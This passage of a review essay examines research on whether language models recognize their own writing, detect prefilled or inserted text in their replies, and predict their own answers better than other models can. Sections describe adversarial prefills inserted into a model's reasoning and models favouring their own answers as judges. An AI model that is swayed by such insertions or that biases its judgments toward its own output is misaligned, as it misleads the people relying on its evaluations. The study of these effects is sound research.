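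A model may therefore pick whichever text it rates higher as its own. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, call this the quality heuristic. It makes a strong model appear to recognize its own writing whenever the alternatives are weak. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the heuristic comes from post-training, which pushes a model toward answers that human raters reward. After that training, the best answer available may also look the most like something the model would write.

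The heuristic fits some of the results on news summaries. Llama 2 could not tell its own summaries from those of the two GPT models, and GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its own from GPT-4's. But GPT-4 was no better at ruling out Llama 2's summaries than at ruling out GPT-3.5's, although human raters ranked Llama 2's lowest.

### Length, openings and tone

A model can also recognize its own text by a superficial feature, such as length. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), Ackerman and Panickssery noticed that Llama 3 8B often wrote longer texts than other authors and was using length as a cue. When they trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model lost most of its ability to tell its own text from other models'. It could still tell its own text from human writing, though usually less well than before.

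Judging by length could involve some self-knowledge, if the model knows that it tends to write long texts. The base model also responded to length, but it tended to attribute the longer text to someone else. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the assistant version had learned about its own habits during post-training. That is possible, but anyone who has used a few chatbots could also guess that the longer text came from the chatbot.

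Models may also recognize their answers by how they open. Llama 3 70B tended to begin by complimenting the user, and Claude 3 Opus often began with a mild refusal before answering anyway. Davidson and colleagues found that Opus identified its own answers 62% of the time when they had no such opening and 82% when they began with a preamble. For Llama 3 70B the figures were 67% and 80%, and answers containing a refusal reached 88%. Both models remained above chance without these cues, so openings cannot be the whole explanation.

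A model shown one text at a time can't compare the lengths or openings of two texts. In this format, Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama 3 8B ranked its own text above a human's 57 to 66% of the time on three of four sets of texts, while the base model was at chance. They then looked for a vector in the model's activations that distinguished its own texts from human ones. Adding this vector could make the model claim to have written any text, and removing the vector cut the share of texts the model claimed from about 50% to under 30%, so the model evidently uses this information. But the texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, and those at the other extreme were unpleasant or technical, so the vector may represent the typical tone of an AI assistant.

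A larger model shows a similar pattern. G.'s *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B gave an 85 to 88% probability that it had written its own summaries, but only 5% for summaries it had written when told to be a pirate. It also claimed its base model's summaries as its own. When it judged summaries under the same persona it had used to write them, the average probability was 78%. An outsider who knew that the writer was playing a pirate could also pick out the pirate's summary, even though the model's answers look like reports that change with its state.

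A model could tell its own text from human text by recognizing AI writing in general, so success at this is weak evidence of self-knowledge. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still tests self-recognition by asking models to choose between an original text and a continuation they wrote. A more private cue would be the probability the model itself assigns to each word. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models process their own text with less uncertainty than other models' text, but Llama 3 8B's judgments about authorship had little connection with these probabilities.

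### Opinions about model families

When models have to name an author, their answers also depend on their assumptions about AI companies. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, GPT and Claude models wrote 40% of the texts but received 94% of the guesses on the shorter texts and 97.7% on the longer ones. At least half of the ten models never named themselves as the author, although most could say which family they belonged to. Telling the models beforehand that one of the ten had written the text made little difference.

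The models' written reasoning suggests why. They associated good writing with GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini. Claude reasoned that Chinese models might have slightly different patterns, and GPT-5 ruled out GPT-5 because it thought that model hadn't been released. These are assumptions learned from training data, and some are out of date. They can explain why models fail to name themselves. They can't easily explain why models succeed at choosing between two unlabeled texts, because that task never requires them to consider a list of companies.

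### Rivals of equal rating

Quality is a less useful cue when the authors are equally good. St. Amand and colleagues ran the largest experiment on this, with 21 models from seven companies. Three of the models took the test both with and without written reasoning, making 24 evaluators. The models responded to 250 prompts, which included how-to articles to summarize, everyday requests, sensitive questions and programming problems. Each evaluator judged its own responses against those of the other models.

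The experimenters showed an evaluator either a pair of responses, one of them its own, or a single response that was equally likely to be its own or another model's. They placed the responses either in a user's message or in the conversation as if they were the evaluator's earlier turns. They showed each pair in both orders. For single responses, they gave equal weight to accepting its own text and rejecting another's, so always answering "yes" would score 50%. When the responses were in a user's message, they also asked separately about quality.

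They measured ability with ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The further an evaluator's rating was above the other author's, the more accurate the evaluator was. The difference in rating accounted for 23 to 34% of the variation in accuracy (R²), after allowing for differences between evaluators and kinds of text. The rate at which evaluators recognized their own writing also rose with the rate at which they preferred it. With pairs of texts, one rate accounted for 61 to 89% of the variation in the other, depending on the kind of text. With single texts the range was 4 to 75%, partly because most scores were close to chance.

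Arena ratings can be used to turn the quality heuristic into a numerical prediction. Voters prefer a model's answers about 64% of the time when it is rated 100 points above its rival. An evaluator that always claims the text a typical voter would prefer should therefore be right 50% of the time against an equal rival, 64% against one rated 100 points lower and 36% against one rated 100 points higher. For pairs in a user's message, the line that St. Amand and colleagues fitted gives about 60%, 75% and 45%. Its slope is close to what the heuristic predicts, but the whole line is about 10 percentage points higher.

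| How evaluators saw the texts | Gain per 100 points of lead | Accuracy against an equal rival | Evaluators reliably above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, in a user's message | 15 points | 59.9% | 17 of 23 |
| Single text, in a user's message | 6 points | 54.0% | 19 of 23 |
| Pair, as earlier turns | 9 points | 59.8% | 9 of 12 |
| Single text, as an earlier turn | 5 points | 51.6% | 8 of 12 |

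The last column counts evaluators whose entire 95% interval was above 50%. An evaluator that judged only by the quality voters see should score 50% against an equal rival, so these results suggest that most evaluators also use something else. When the texts were shown in pairs within a user's message, Qwen 3.0 80B scored 78%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75% and Claude Opus 4.1 72%. On single texts, Qwen and Gemini fell to about 51% and Opus to 62%. Qwen and Gemini seem to need the other text for comparison, whereas Opus can recognize its own style to some extent without it.

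This remaining accuracy might still come from judgments of quality. The training that shapes how a model writes may also shape which text it prefers. Two models with equal ratings could then each prefer their own answers, and each would score above chance by claiming the text it prefers. In that case, one would expect recognition and preference to be closely linked, as they are. To test this, researchers could fit the same line to the models' preferences. If evaluators also prefer their own text about 60% of the time against equal rivals, no accuracy is left for recognition to explain. Length and correctness could also contribute, since the experimenters controlled for neither.

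Some of the figures also depend heavily on the fitted line. Llama 3.1 8B scored below chance on several kinds of text, yet its estimated accuracy in pairs against an equal rival is 64%. Every other rated model is at least 80 points above it, so this estimate comes from extending the line to a point where Llama has no data. The intervals are also too narrow, because they don't account for all the evaluators having judged text by the same authors.

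St. Amand and colleagues tried to avoid relying on the line by keeping only rivals rated within 20 points of each other. In pairwise comparisons, stronger evaluators were then hardly more accurate than weaker ones, as the quality heuristic predicts. The correlations between strength and accuracy were 0.03 to 0.27, down from 0.58 to 0.80. Some models still beat chance, including Qwen 3.0 80B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but too few comparisons remain to settle the matter. Llama 3.1 8B has no rival that close, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has only Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning version of Kimi-K2. Many of the remaining pairs come from one company, whose models may write alike or share other features that affect the result. Equal ratings also don't guarantee equal quality on a particular task, since a model can be better than its rival at code and worse at summaries.

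### Preferring its own text

A model that favors its own text when acting as a judge may be recognizing it. Panickssery and colleagues found that people preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. GPT-4 favored its own summaries more than people did. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples of picking out their own summaries. Recognition rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries also increased.

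They take this as evidence that recognition causes the preference. But the training taught each model to answer with the number beside a certain kind of text, and the model may simply have kept doing so when asked about quality instead. St. Amand and colleagues similarly trained GPT-OSS 20B, but to claim text by a different model, Qwen 3.0 30B. When GPT-OSS later ranked answers by quality, Qwen's rose by an average of 1.14 places. GPT-OSS's preference had shifted toward the style it had learned to pick, even though that style was another model's.

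Another difficulty is that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better, as *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found on tasks with known solutions. Researchers have therefore looked at cases where a model acting as judge chooses its own wrong answer over a right one. But a model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which solution is right, so it will sometimes choose its own by mistake.

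Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a control for this. They took questions that the judge had got wrong and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, authorship did not affect its earlier choices. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average probability of 33% to its own wrong answers and 5 points more to other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

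They also reran the experiment on news summaries, using cases where GPT-5 had judged a model's own summary to be the worse of two. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summary than a replacement from another model that had lost to the same rival. This is weaker evidence than the mathematics result, because the replacements may still have been better than the summaries they replaced. Some self-preference also remained on MMLU exam questions, where Llama 3.3 70B favored its own wrong answers by 23 points and larger models tended to show more of the effect.

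A model that knows it wrote something doesn't necessarily defend it. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), Guey and Bougault gave models instructions that a program could check, such as writing entirely in capitals. They collected 85 drafts that broke an instruction and found a correction for each that the program confirmed. The model that wrote the draft judged the correction in the same conversation, so it didn't need to recognize its own style. Models judging corrections to their own drafts rejected 15.3% of the good corrections, and judges new to the conversation rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 percentage points has a 95% interval from −12.9 to 2.7, so there is no clear sign that models resisted correction of their own writing.

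The new judges came from different model families, though, and some were much stricter than others. Their rejection rates ranged from 9 to 44%, compared with 14 to 18% among authors. A fresh copy of the author would have been a better comparison, because it would differ from the author only in whether the draft was part of its own conversation.

### An outsider with samples

A text contains plenty of evidence about who wrote it. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier on many samples from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. The classifier identified which model wrote new texts 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and shuffling the words barely lowered its accuracy. It has no access to any of the five models, yet it recognizes their writing far better than most models recognize their own. The comparison is uneven, because the classifier was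 trained on many labeled samples, while the models had to rely on whatever they had already learned about their own style.

None of these experiments tests whether a different model could recognize the author's writing equally well after seeing samples of it. For example, an experimenter could show GPT-4.1 twenty labeled samples by Claude Opus 4.1, then ask it to find Claude's text in new pairs. The other text in each pair should come from a third model and match Claude's in length and quality. Claude would judge the same pairs, once without the samples and once with them. If GPT-4.1 did as well as Claude, recognition would require only familiarity with a style, which any reader can acquire.

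If Claude did better even when both models had the samples, it might know something about its writing that the samples don't reveal, or it might just be a better judge of style. To distinguish these, the experimenter would need to repeat the test with the roles reversed, giving Claude samples of GPT-4.1's writing. If each model did better on its own text, that would be much harder to explain without some form of privileged access.

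## Telling its own replies from inserted text

Within a conversation, a model has more information than in those tests of authorship, because it has already computed activations for everything before the reply, including its predictions of what the reply would be. Many developer interfaces let a user write part or all of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. A model that can tell a prefilled reply from one it generated may be using those earlier activations, or it may just be reacting to how strange the reply is.

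### An unexpected "bread"

Lindsey showed Claude models a short sentence and asked what word came to mind. Before a model could answer, Lindsey filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. Lindsey then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically called it an accident.

Lindsey then used concept injection, which adds a vector representing a concept to a model's activations without changing the text. To get the vector for "bread", Lindsey took the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. When Lindsey added this vector to the activations for the sentence before the inserted word, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned "bread" less often and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

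The main experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words, with several controls. A vector for a different word did not have the same effect, so the model wasn't responding to just any disturbance. Adding the "bread" vector only to the follow-up question also failed to produce the effect, so representing bread while answering wasn't enough. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the vector had overwritten what the model had read.

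Among the Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed a smaller one. Lindsey scored each model at whichever layer and injection strength worked best, which exaggerates small effects. If a model's true rate of disowning the words were 90% at every setting, and each setting had 50 trials, the lowest of 50 settings would show a rate of about 80% by chance alone.

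The text was the same with and without the vector, so someone who read only the conversation would have to give the same answer both times. The model's answer changed, so it must depend on activations from before the inserted word. Lindsey suggests that these activations hold the model's earlier intention, meaning its prediction of what it would say. But the vector changed how the model represented the sentence itself, starting a little over halfway through its layers. That could have changed anything the model later worked out from the sentence, including a fresh judgment about whether "bread" was a natural response. The experiment shows that the model used more than the words in the conversation, but it doesn't show that the model looked up a stored plan.

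### What surprise can explain

A model could also pass this test by reacting to surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A token with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1% has about 6.6 bits. A model that called a reply an accident whenever its surprise was above some threshold would disown "bread", because the word was improbable. It would accept "bread" after the matching vector had made the word more probable, but not after a vector for another word. A vector added to the follow-up question would come too late to change how surprising "bread" had been. Lindsey's controls therefore don't rule this explanation out.

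The threshold rule uses the model's own probabilities, which are specific to that model. But it would respond the same way to an odd word from the user, and nothing in it represents the model having intended to say anything.

When a model judges whether it wrote a single word, it may have little to go on besides how surprising the word is. The only record an ordinary language model keeps of picking a word is the word itself. If the model gave "bread" a 1% chance and happened to pick it, its activations afterwards would be the same as if a user had typed "bread" there. A model that relies on surprise would deny writing an improbable word that it had produced, and claim a probable one that someone else had inserted.

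A longer reply contains more evidence. Let p be the author's probabilities for the next token and q the reader's. The reader's average surprise per token is

−Σ p log q = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the author's probabilities, which is also the author's average surprise. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the reader's probabilities are from the author's. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. So on average, no reader finds a text less surprising than its author does.

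A model's own text is not necessarily the least surprising text it reads. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. Model A gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while model B writes more predictably, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The table shows the average surprise in bits per token.

| | Read by A | Read by B |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by A | 0.88 | 1.35 |
| Text written by B | 0.58 | 0.29 |

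Each model predicts its own text better than the other model does. But A predicts B's bland text better than its own, so if A claimed whichever text it predicted best, it would claim B's. To identify the author reliably, A would have to compare how well it predicts each text with how well B would, and that requires information about how B writes, which is not self-knowledge.

### Lower uncertainty on its own text

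In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey measured a different quantity, the entropy of a model's output. Surprise measures how unlikely the model found the token it just read, while output entropy measures its uncertainty about the next one. Surprise can be high when output entropy is low. For example, a model may give "Genghis" a low probability but, after reading it, be almost certain that "Khan" will follow.

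Output entropy was three to four times lower when models were processing their own replies than when they were processing other text. For Llama 3.1 70B, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Those texts differ in format and kind as well as author, so a fairer comparison used five models' replies to the same 20 questions, such as how airplanes stay in the sky. Each model had lower entropy on its own replies than on any other model's, so the difference can't be due to one model's replies being easier for every model to predict. The pattern also held when all five models had written as pirates, so it doesn't depend on the usual tone of an AI assistant.

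The advantage was roughly zero in models with about 2 billion weights and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. It was also absent in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, but that model had not written any of the replies it was reading. A better test used versions of the 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 from different stages of its training, each reading its own text. The base model showed no advantage. An advantage appeared after fine-tuning on example replies, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn. Further training on preferences between replies extended it to other formats.

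To find out whether surprise affects output entropy, Asvin G. and Lindsey added a single token to a fixed context, choosing it from different points in the model's ranking of likely tokens. They then measured how the entropy changed from H to H′. If S is the surprise of the added token, the results roughly fit a line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

A token that was more surprising than expected raised the model's uncertainty about the next token (its output entropy), and an unsurprising one lowered it. The slope of this relationship, a, was similar for the chat model in a conversation and for both the chat and base models reading web pages. The experimenters also found directions in the activations that track surprise, and pushing the activations along them raised or lowered output entropy. Pushing along directions that track entropy had almost no effect. So an internal signal of surprise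 is one of the causes of output entropy.

Surprise could therefore explain why each of the five models was most certain on its own text. When a model's text is sampled from its unaltered probabilities, S equals H on average, so the first term on the right averages about zero. For any two models, we can add up how much higher each one's average surprise is on the other's text than on its own. The entropies cancel, leaving KL(A‖B) + KL(B‖A), which is positive whenever the models differ, so at least one of them must have higher average surprise on the other's text. In the two-token example, the sum is −0.30 for A plus 1.06 for B, or 0.76. Both models will have higher average surprise on the other's text if their texts differ enough to outweigh the difference in their entropies, which may well be true of five large chat models from different companies.

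The same reasoning may explain why the base version of OLMo 3 showed no advantage. Base models tend to write more varied text than chat models, so, as with A, a base model's own text may be no easier for it to predict than a chat model's polished replies.

But surprise explains only part of the line. The intercept β was near zero outside conversations but strongly negative at the start of a chat reply, where uncertainty fell even when the added token was exactly as surprising as the model expected. Something else about the chat format, or about being in the assistant's turn, makes the model more certain. Post-training might do this by making models more confident in that position, whoever wrote the text.

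### Asking directly about a prefill

If models deny writing a reply because of surprise, the internal signal of surprise should also affect their answers about prefilling. In Llama 3.1 70B, it apparently does not.

Asvin G. and Lindsey told the model there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the beginning of its answer, then had it answer a question and judge whether this had happened. The questions came in pairs, one open and one specific, such as "Think of a food" and "Describe haggis". The chat model picks much the same topic each time it gets an open question, so an answer to "Think of a food" that begins "Haggis is" usually differs from what it would have said. For the five subjects where the model reliably detected such openings, it gave a probability of 56 to 99% that someone else had written them.

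The experimenters then replaced the model's stored activations for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis", leaving the visible text unchanged. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell below 1% in four subjects and to 16% in the fifth. When the model had freely chosen another food, the same replacement could make it falsely report a prefill. This worked in all eight subjects they tried, although the best moment for the replacement varied.

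The replacement worked even when the experimenters made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began examining it. By then the model had already processed the inserted words and computed how surprising they were. The experimenters also split the replacement's effect into two parts. The part in the directions that track surprise and entropy did not change the verdict, and the rest reproduced the whole effect. The model must be comparing the answer with the activations for the question when it gives its verdict, rather than using a stored measure of surprise. This agrees with the earlier finding on Llama 3 8B's judgments about authorship.

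This is good evidence that surprise doesn't explain Llama's verdicts, but another simple explanation remains. The activations for "Describe haggis" contain the user's request as well as any plan the model formed in response. Someone who believed the user had asked about haggis would find an answer about haggis normal and an answer about pizza suspicious. The model may just be checking whether the answer fits the request, which any reader of the conversation could do. To tell whether the model is checking the answer against its plan or against the request, an experimenter would have to change the plan without changing the request. Lindsey's experiment comes closer, because the sentence never mentions bread, but the vector still came from a request to talk about bread.

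It also isn't certain that Claude handles "bread" the way Llama handles haggis. Lindsey added the vector either to the sentence, before the model read "bread", or to the later question. Changing the activations for the sentence after the model has read "bread" would show whether Claude also makes the comparison late.

Models don't always disown an odd reply. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) inserted harmless text unrelated to the request. Qwen models claimed this text about as often as they claimed their own replies, while Gemma models claimed it less often.

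### Finding the edit in a story

A model that only has to say whether someone tampered with its reply can do fairly well by noticing that something is off. Finding the tampered part is harder. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had one model write a story, then had either another model or the same one change part of it. The first model then had to say which part had changed. Across six leading models and 36,000 stories, accuracy was consistently above chance but varied widely between pairs of models. One model could be good at finding another's edits while the other was poor at finding its own.

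A model could do this by choosing the most surprising passage. The two-token example shows why the results would then be lopsided. When A edits B's story, B's average surprise rises from 0.29 to 1.35 bits per token, so the edit stands out. But A's average surprise falls from 0.88 to 0.58 when B edits A's story, so A would look for the edit in the wrong place.

Zhu and colleagues also found that accuracy fell in longer stories and that edits near the beginning or end were the hardest to find. Surprise could produce this pattern too. A longer story has more passages that might be surprising by chance. An edit near the beginning has little text before it to show what is normal for the story, and an edit near the end has few later sentences to clash with. An edit that breaks the plot would stand out to any careful reader, so a model could succeed at this task without having written the story.

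### Detecting an insertion and resisting it

Newer models sometimes abandon an inserted argument without reporting that anyone inserted it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* using everyday choices, such as indie or blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven different wordings. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn.

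Claude Opus 4.5 identified inserted text that argued against its usual choice in 9 to 35% of cases, depending on where the text appeared. It never mistook an unaltered reply for inserted text. In signal detection terms, it had a very strict criterion for classifying text as inserted. With the most favorable prompting, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning, but warning models about possible prefills also increased false alarms.

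Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual choice without identifying the text as inserted. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detecting an insertion and resisting it was 0.08. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Claude models detected it much more often but were not consistently more likely to resist it. The side the text argued for had a large effect on resistance and a smaller one on detection.

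A model could resist inserted text without recognizing that it didn't write it. For example, a model that prefers indie games may say so again after reading a case for blockbusters, whoever wrote it. Detection seems to depend mainly on style. The model may find an unfamiliar style surprising, or it may have learned what its own writing is like. Wang and colleagues had no access to the models' activations, so they couldn't use them to distinguish these explanations.

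In another test, they replaced single assistant turns in existing conversations and asked 14 models which turns had been tampered with. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. But the original turns came from public collections of conversations, so the tested models had not written those either. The score shows that a model can notice a turn that doesn't belong, which is different from recognizing text it wrote itself.

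Records of longer programming tasks contained even simpler cues. Software used in the experiment had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that it had not written those messages. Removing the tags substantially changed how often it disowned the messages. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded, much as models in other tests claim the better text. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

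## Predicting its own answers better than another model can

A model judging an existing reply can use the reply's style, its quality or how surprising it is. It doesn't have these clues when it must predict a reply before it is written. But a correct prediction doesn't prove self-knowledge, because anyone familiar with chatbots might have predicted the same reply. Researchers therefore use a cross-model comparison, in which a second model gets the same information about the first and tries to make the same predictions.

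### Two models predict one

Binder and colleagues set the pattern for these comparisons by asking models about hypothetical prompts. In one kind of question, they gave a model a sequence such as "sheep, lion, cow" and asked what the second letter of its answer would be if someone asked it for the next animal. They asked for a property of the answer because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the hypothetical part and just respond to the prompt. The models could not write out any reasoning first.

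With Llama 3.1 70B as the model to predict and GPT-4o as the outsider, the experiment had four steps.

1. Record Llama's answers to six sets of prompts, including Wikipedia sentences to complete, sequences of countries or colors, and multiple-choice science questions. Note properties of each answer, such as its first word or whether it begins with a vowel.
2. Fine-tune Llama on about 30,000 questions about these properties, with the correct responses.
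3. Record the answers of the fine-tuned Llama, because the training may have changed them slightly. Fine-tune GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about these answers.
4. Ask both models about the fine-tuned Llama's answers to six new sets of prompts, including sequences of animals and sentences from stories. The properties are the same as in training.

The experimenters also ran the comparison in the other direction.

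| Model predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4 also predicted its own answers better than another model could, but GPT-3.5's lead was only 0.8 points. The ability depended on the training. Before training, GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 32.6% of the time, little better than always giving the most common response to each kind of question.

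The trained models could also predict how often they would give each answer. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. On animal sequences, the average gap between Llama's predictions and its actual frequencies fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 with self-prediction training, but only to 21.3 with cross-training. The training records contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, so Llama could not have learned from them how often it gives other answers. Llama's advantage in calibration was not clear for every property, and it was missing, for example, when the question was whether Llama would choose one of a given set of options.

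### Changing the model afterwards

A model might do well on this test by memorizing a description of itself during training. To check, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed its answers to other prompts. The new training included no questions about the properties of its answers. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. The difference remained after the experimenters accounted for whether the new answers were easier to guess.

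A memorized description would have favored the old answers, so this result is good evidence that GPT-4o was not relying on one. It is weaker evidence that an outsider could not have predicted the new answers equally well. Binder and colleagues argue that another model fine-tuned on the same 1,000 answers would probably not have changed in the same way. That is plausible, but an outsider who knew that GPT-4o was now imitating Claude could have predicted some of the changes.

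### Tasks without an advantage

The models did badly when the property depended on a long reply. Most did no better than always guessing the most common response when they had to predict the name of a story's main character, the length of a reply or whether a film review they wrote would be positive.

On another task, the outsider did about as well as the models predicting themselves. Chatbots sometimes abandon an answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", and Llama learned to predict with 74.5% accuracy whether it would do this, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's records, reached 76.5%. The training also had little effect on broader tests of self-knowledge. The only clear improvement was on a test where the model predicts its own next token, which closely resembles the training.

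### Running the answer internally

Self-simulation, in which the model works out its answer in the usual way and then identifies the property it was asked about, could explain both the successes and the failures. The model would have to do both steps in a single pass through its layers. One pass may be enough to work out the first word of a short answer, but a model can't write a whole story internally before naming its main character. Self-simulation also fits the calibration result, because the model's probabilities for the next token already include the less likely answers. It fits the result with Claude's answers too, because training that changes a model's answers also changes what it would find by simulating them.

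If this is how the models do it, the 30,000 examples may only have taught them to describe a word before producing it. GPT-4o may have used the same skill to predict Llama's answers. It could work out its own next animal, report the second letter and be right whenever Llama's animal had the same second letter. Ignoring lucky guesses, its accuracy on Llama would then be its accuracy on itself multiplied by how often the two models' answers share the property being predicted. GPT-4o's accuracy was 49.4% on itself and 31.8% on Llama, so the answers would have to share the property on about 64% of prompts. Llama's predictions of GPT-4o would require about 75%.

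Anyone with the recorded answers could check this by counting how often the properties match. If the outsider does no better than this rule predicts, it learned almost nothing about the other model from the records. The size of the self-prediction advantage would then mostly measure how different the two models are.

### Whether the outsider had a fair chance

The self-prediction advantage can't come from a difference in general ability, because GPT-4o and Llama each predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. A shortage of records is also unlikely to explain the advantage, because in a separate analysis GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped rising after about 10,000 records, at 35.2%.

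The kind of records may matter more than their number. Knowing which color Llama names after "red, blue, green" doesn't help much in predicting which animal it names after "sheep, lion, cow". Llama doesn't need such records, because it can compute the animal itself. When Binder and colleagues tested new prompts from the same sets they had used in training, every model except GPT-3.5 still had an advantage in predicting itself, so unfamiliar tasks aren't the whole explanation. But an outside model that could test Llama on a few hundred similar sequences might do much better than one that learned from a fixed set of records.

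### No model is more similar to a model than itself

If models predict others by consulting their own inclinations, they will predict similar models better than different ones. Every model is most similar to itself, so it would predict its own answers better than any other model could. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tried to separate this effect from self-knowledge. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights, without training them further. Some were versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

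The main experiment used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The experimenters measured each model's direct preference by how much more probability it assigned to one sentence than the other. They measured its prompted preference by asking it questions such as which sentence was better English. They then calculated how well each model's prompted preferences predicted its own direct preferences and those of every other model.

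Models usually picked the right sentence in both their prompted and direct preferences, but the two were only weakly related. On pairs where the models disagreed, the correlation never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's prompted preferences predicted the direct preferences of its near-identical versions about as well as its own. After accounting for similarity between models, Song and colleagues found no additional advantage for a model predicting itself. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in a text, gave the same result.

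Near-identical models are a good control for similarity, but they also make self-knowledge hard to detect. Suppose model A's prompted preferences depend only on its own direct preferences, plus noise, and that the correlation between them is r. If A's direct preferences have a correlation of ρ with model B's, then

correlation of A's prompted preferences with B's direct preferences = r · ρ

With r = 0.2 and ρ = 0.95, A's prompted preferences have a correlation of 0.20 with its own direct preferences and 0.19 with B's. Few experiments could detect that difference. The formula also implies that a model drawing entirely on its own state would show no advantage beyond what similarity predicts. Plotted against ρ, the correlations lie on a straight line, and A is the point where ρ = 1.

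Suppose instead that A's prompted preferences come from knowledge of grammar that all the models share. Quirks that only A has contribute to its perfect similarity to itself, but they don't help its prompted preferences predict its direct ones. The point for A paired with itself should then fall below the line. The data somewhat support this. At a given level of similarity, pairs of different models, whether from the same family or unrelated, had correlations about 0.05 higher than a model paired with itself. This is better evidence against self-knowledge than the missing advantage, although combining 21 models of very different ability in one analysis could distort the line.

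The result is consistent with the cross-prediction experiment, where models were also poor at predicting themselves before training. It makes it less likely that models use their own probabilities to predict their answers without being trained to, but it can't show what they would do after training.

### Explaining features and hints

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did train their models, and they report that a model explains its own computations better than another model does. In one task, a model received a vector from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and had to describe the kind of text that produces it, such as city names. When the vector was an individual feature, the table shows how closely the description matched an existing one. When it was an entire activation, the table shows how well the description predicted the activations.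 Both scores are out of 100.

| Model giving the description | Individual features | Entire activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B described its own activations much better than Qwen did, but Llama 3 8B, the previous version of Llama, described them just as well. The two Llama models have the same design and very similar activations. Li and colleagues themselves found that models generally did better the more their activations resembled the target's. Gemma 2 9B's assistant version scored 57.1 at explaining Gemma 2 9B, which scored only 43.5 at explaining itself. Every model received the vector it had to describe, so none had private information. The advantage seems to come from familiarity with the vector's format,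 which closely related models also have.

Another task used multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: A" at the end. A model had to predict whether Qwen3 8B's answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. After training, Qwen was right about itself 83.4% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B was right about Qwen 58.1% of the time. Qwen also predicted the effect of replacing some of its own activations better than Llama did (64.0% versus 54.1%). When the experimenters reversed the roles, Llama did better than Qwen.

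The gap on hints is large, but the comparison included no close relative of Qwen, so similarity could explain it. The task also suits self-simulation, because predicting Qwen's answer without the hint mostly means answering the question the way Qwen would.

### Two later studies without a consistent advantage

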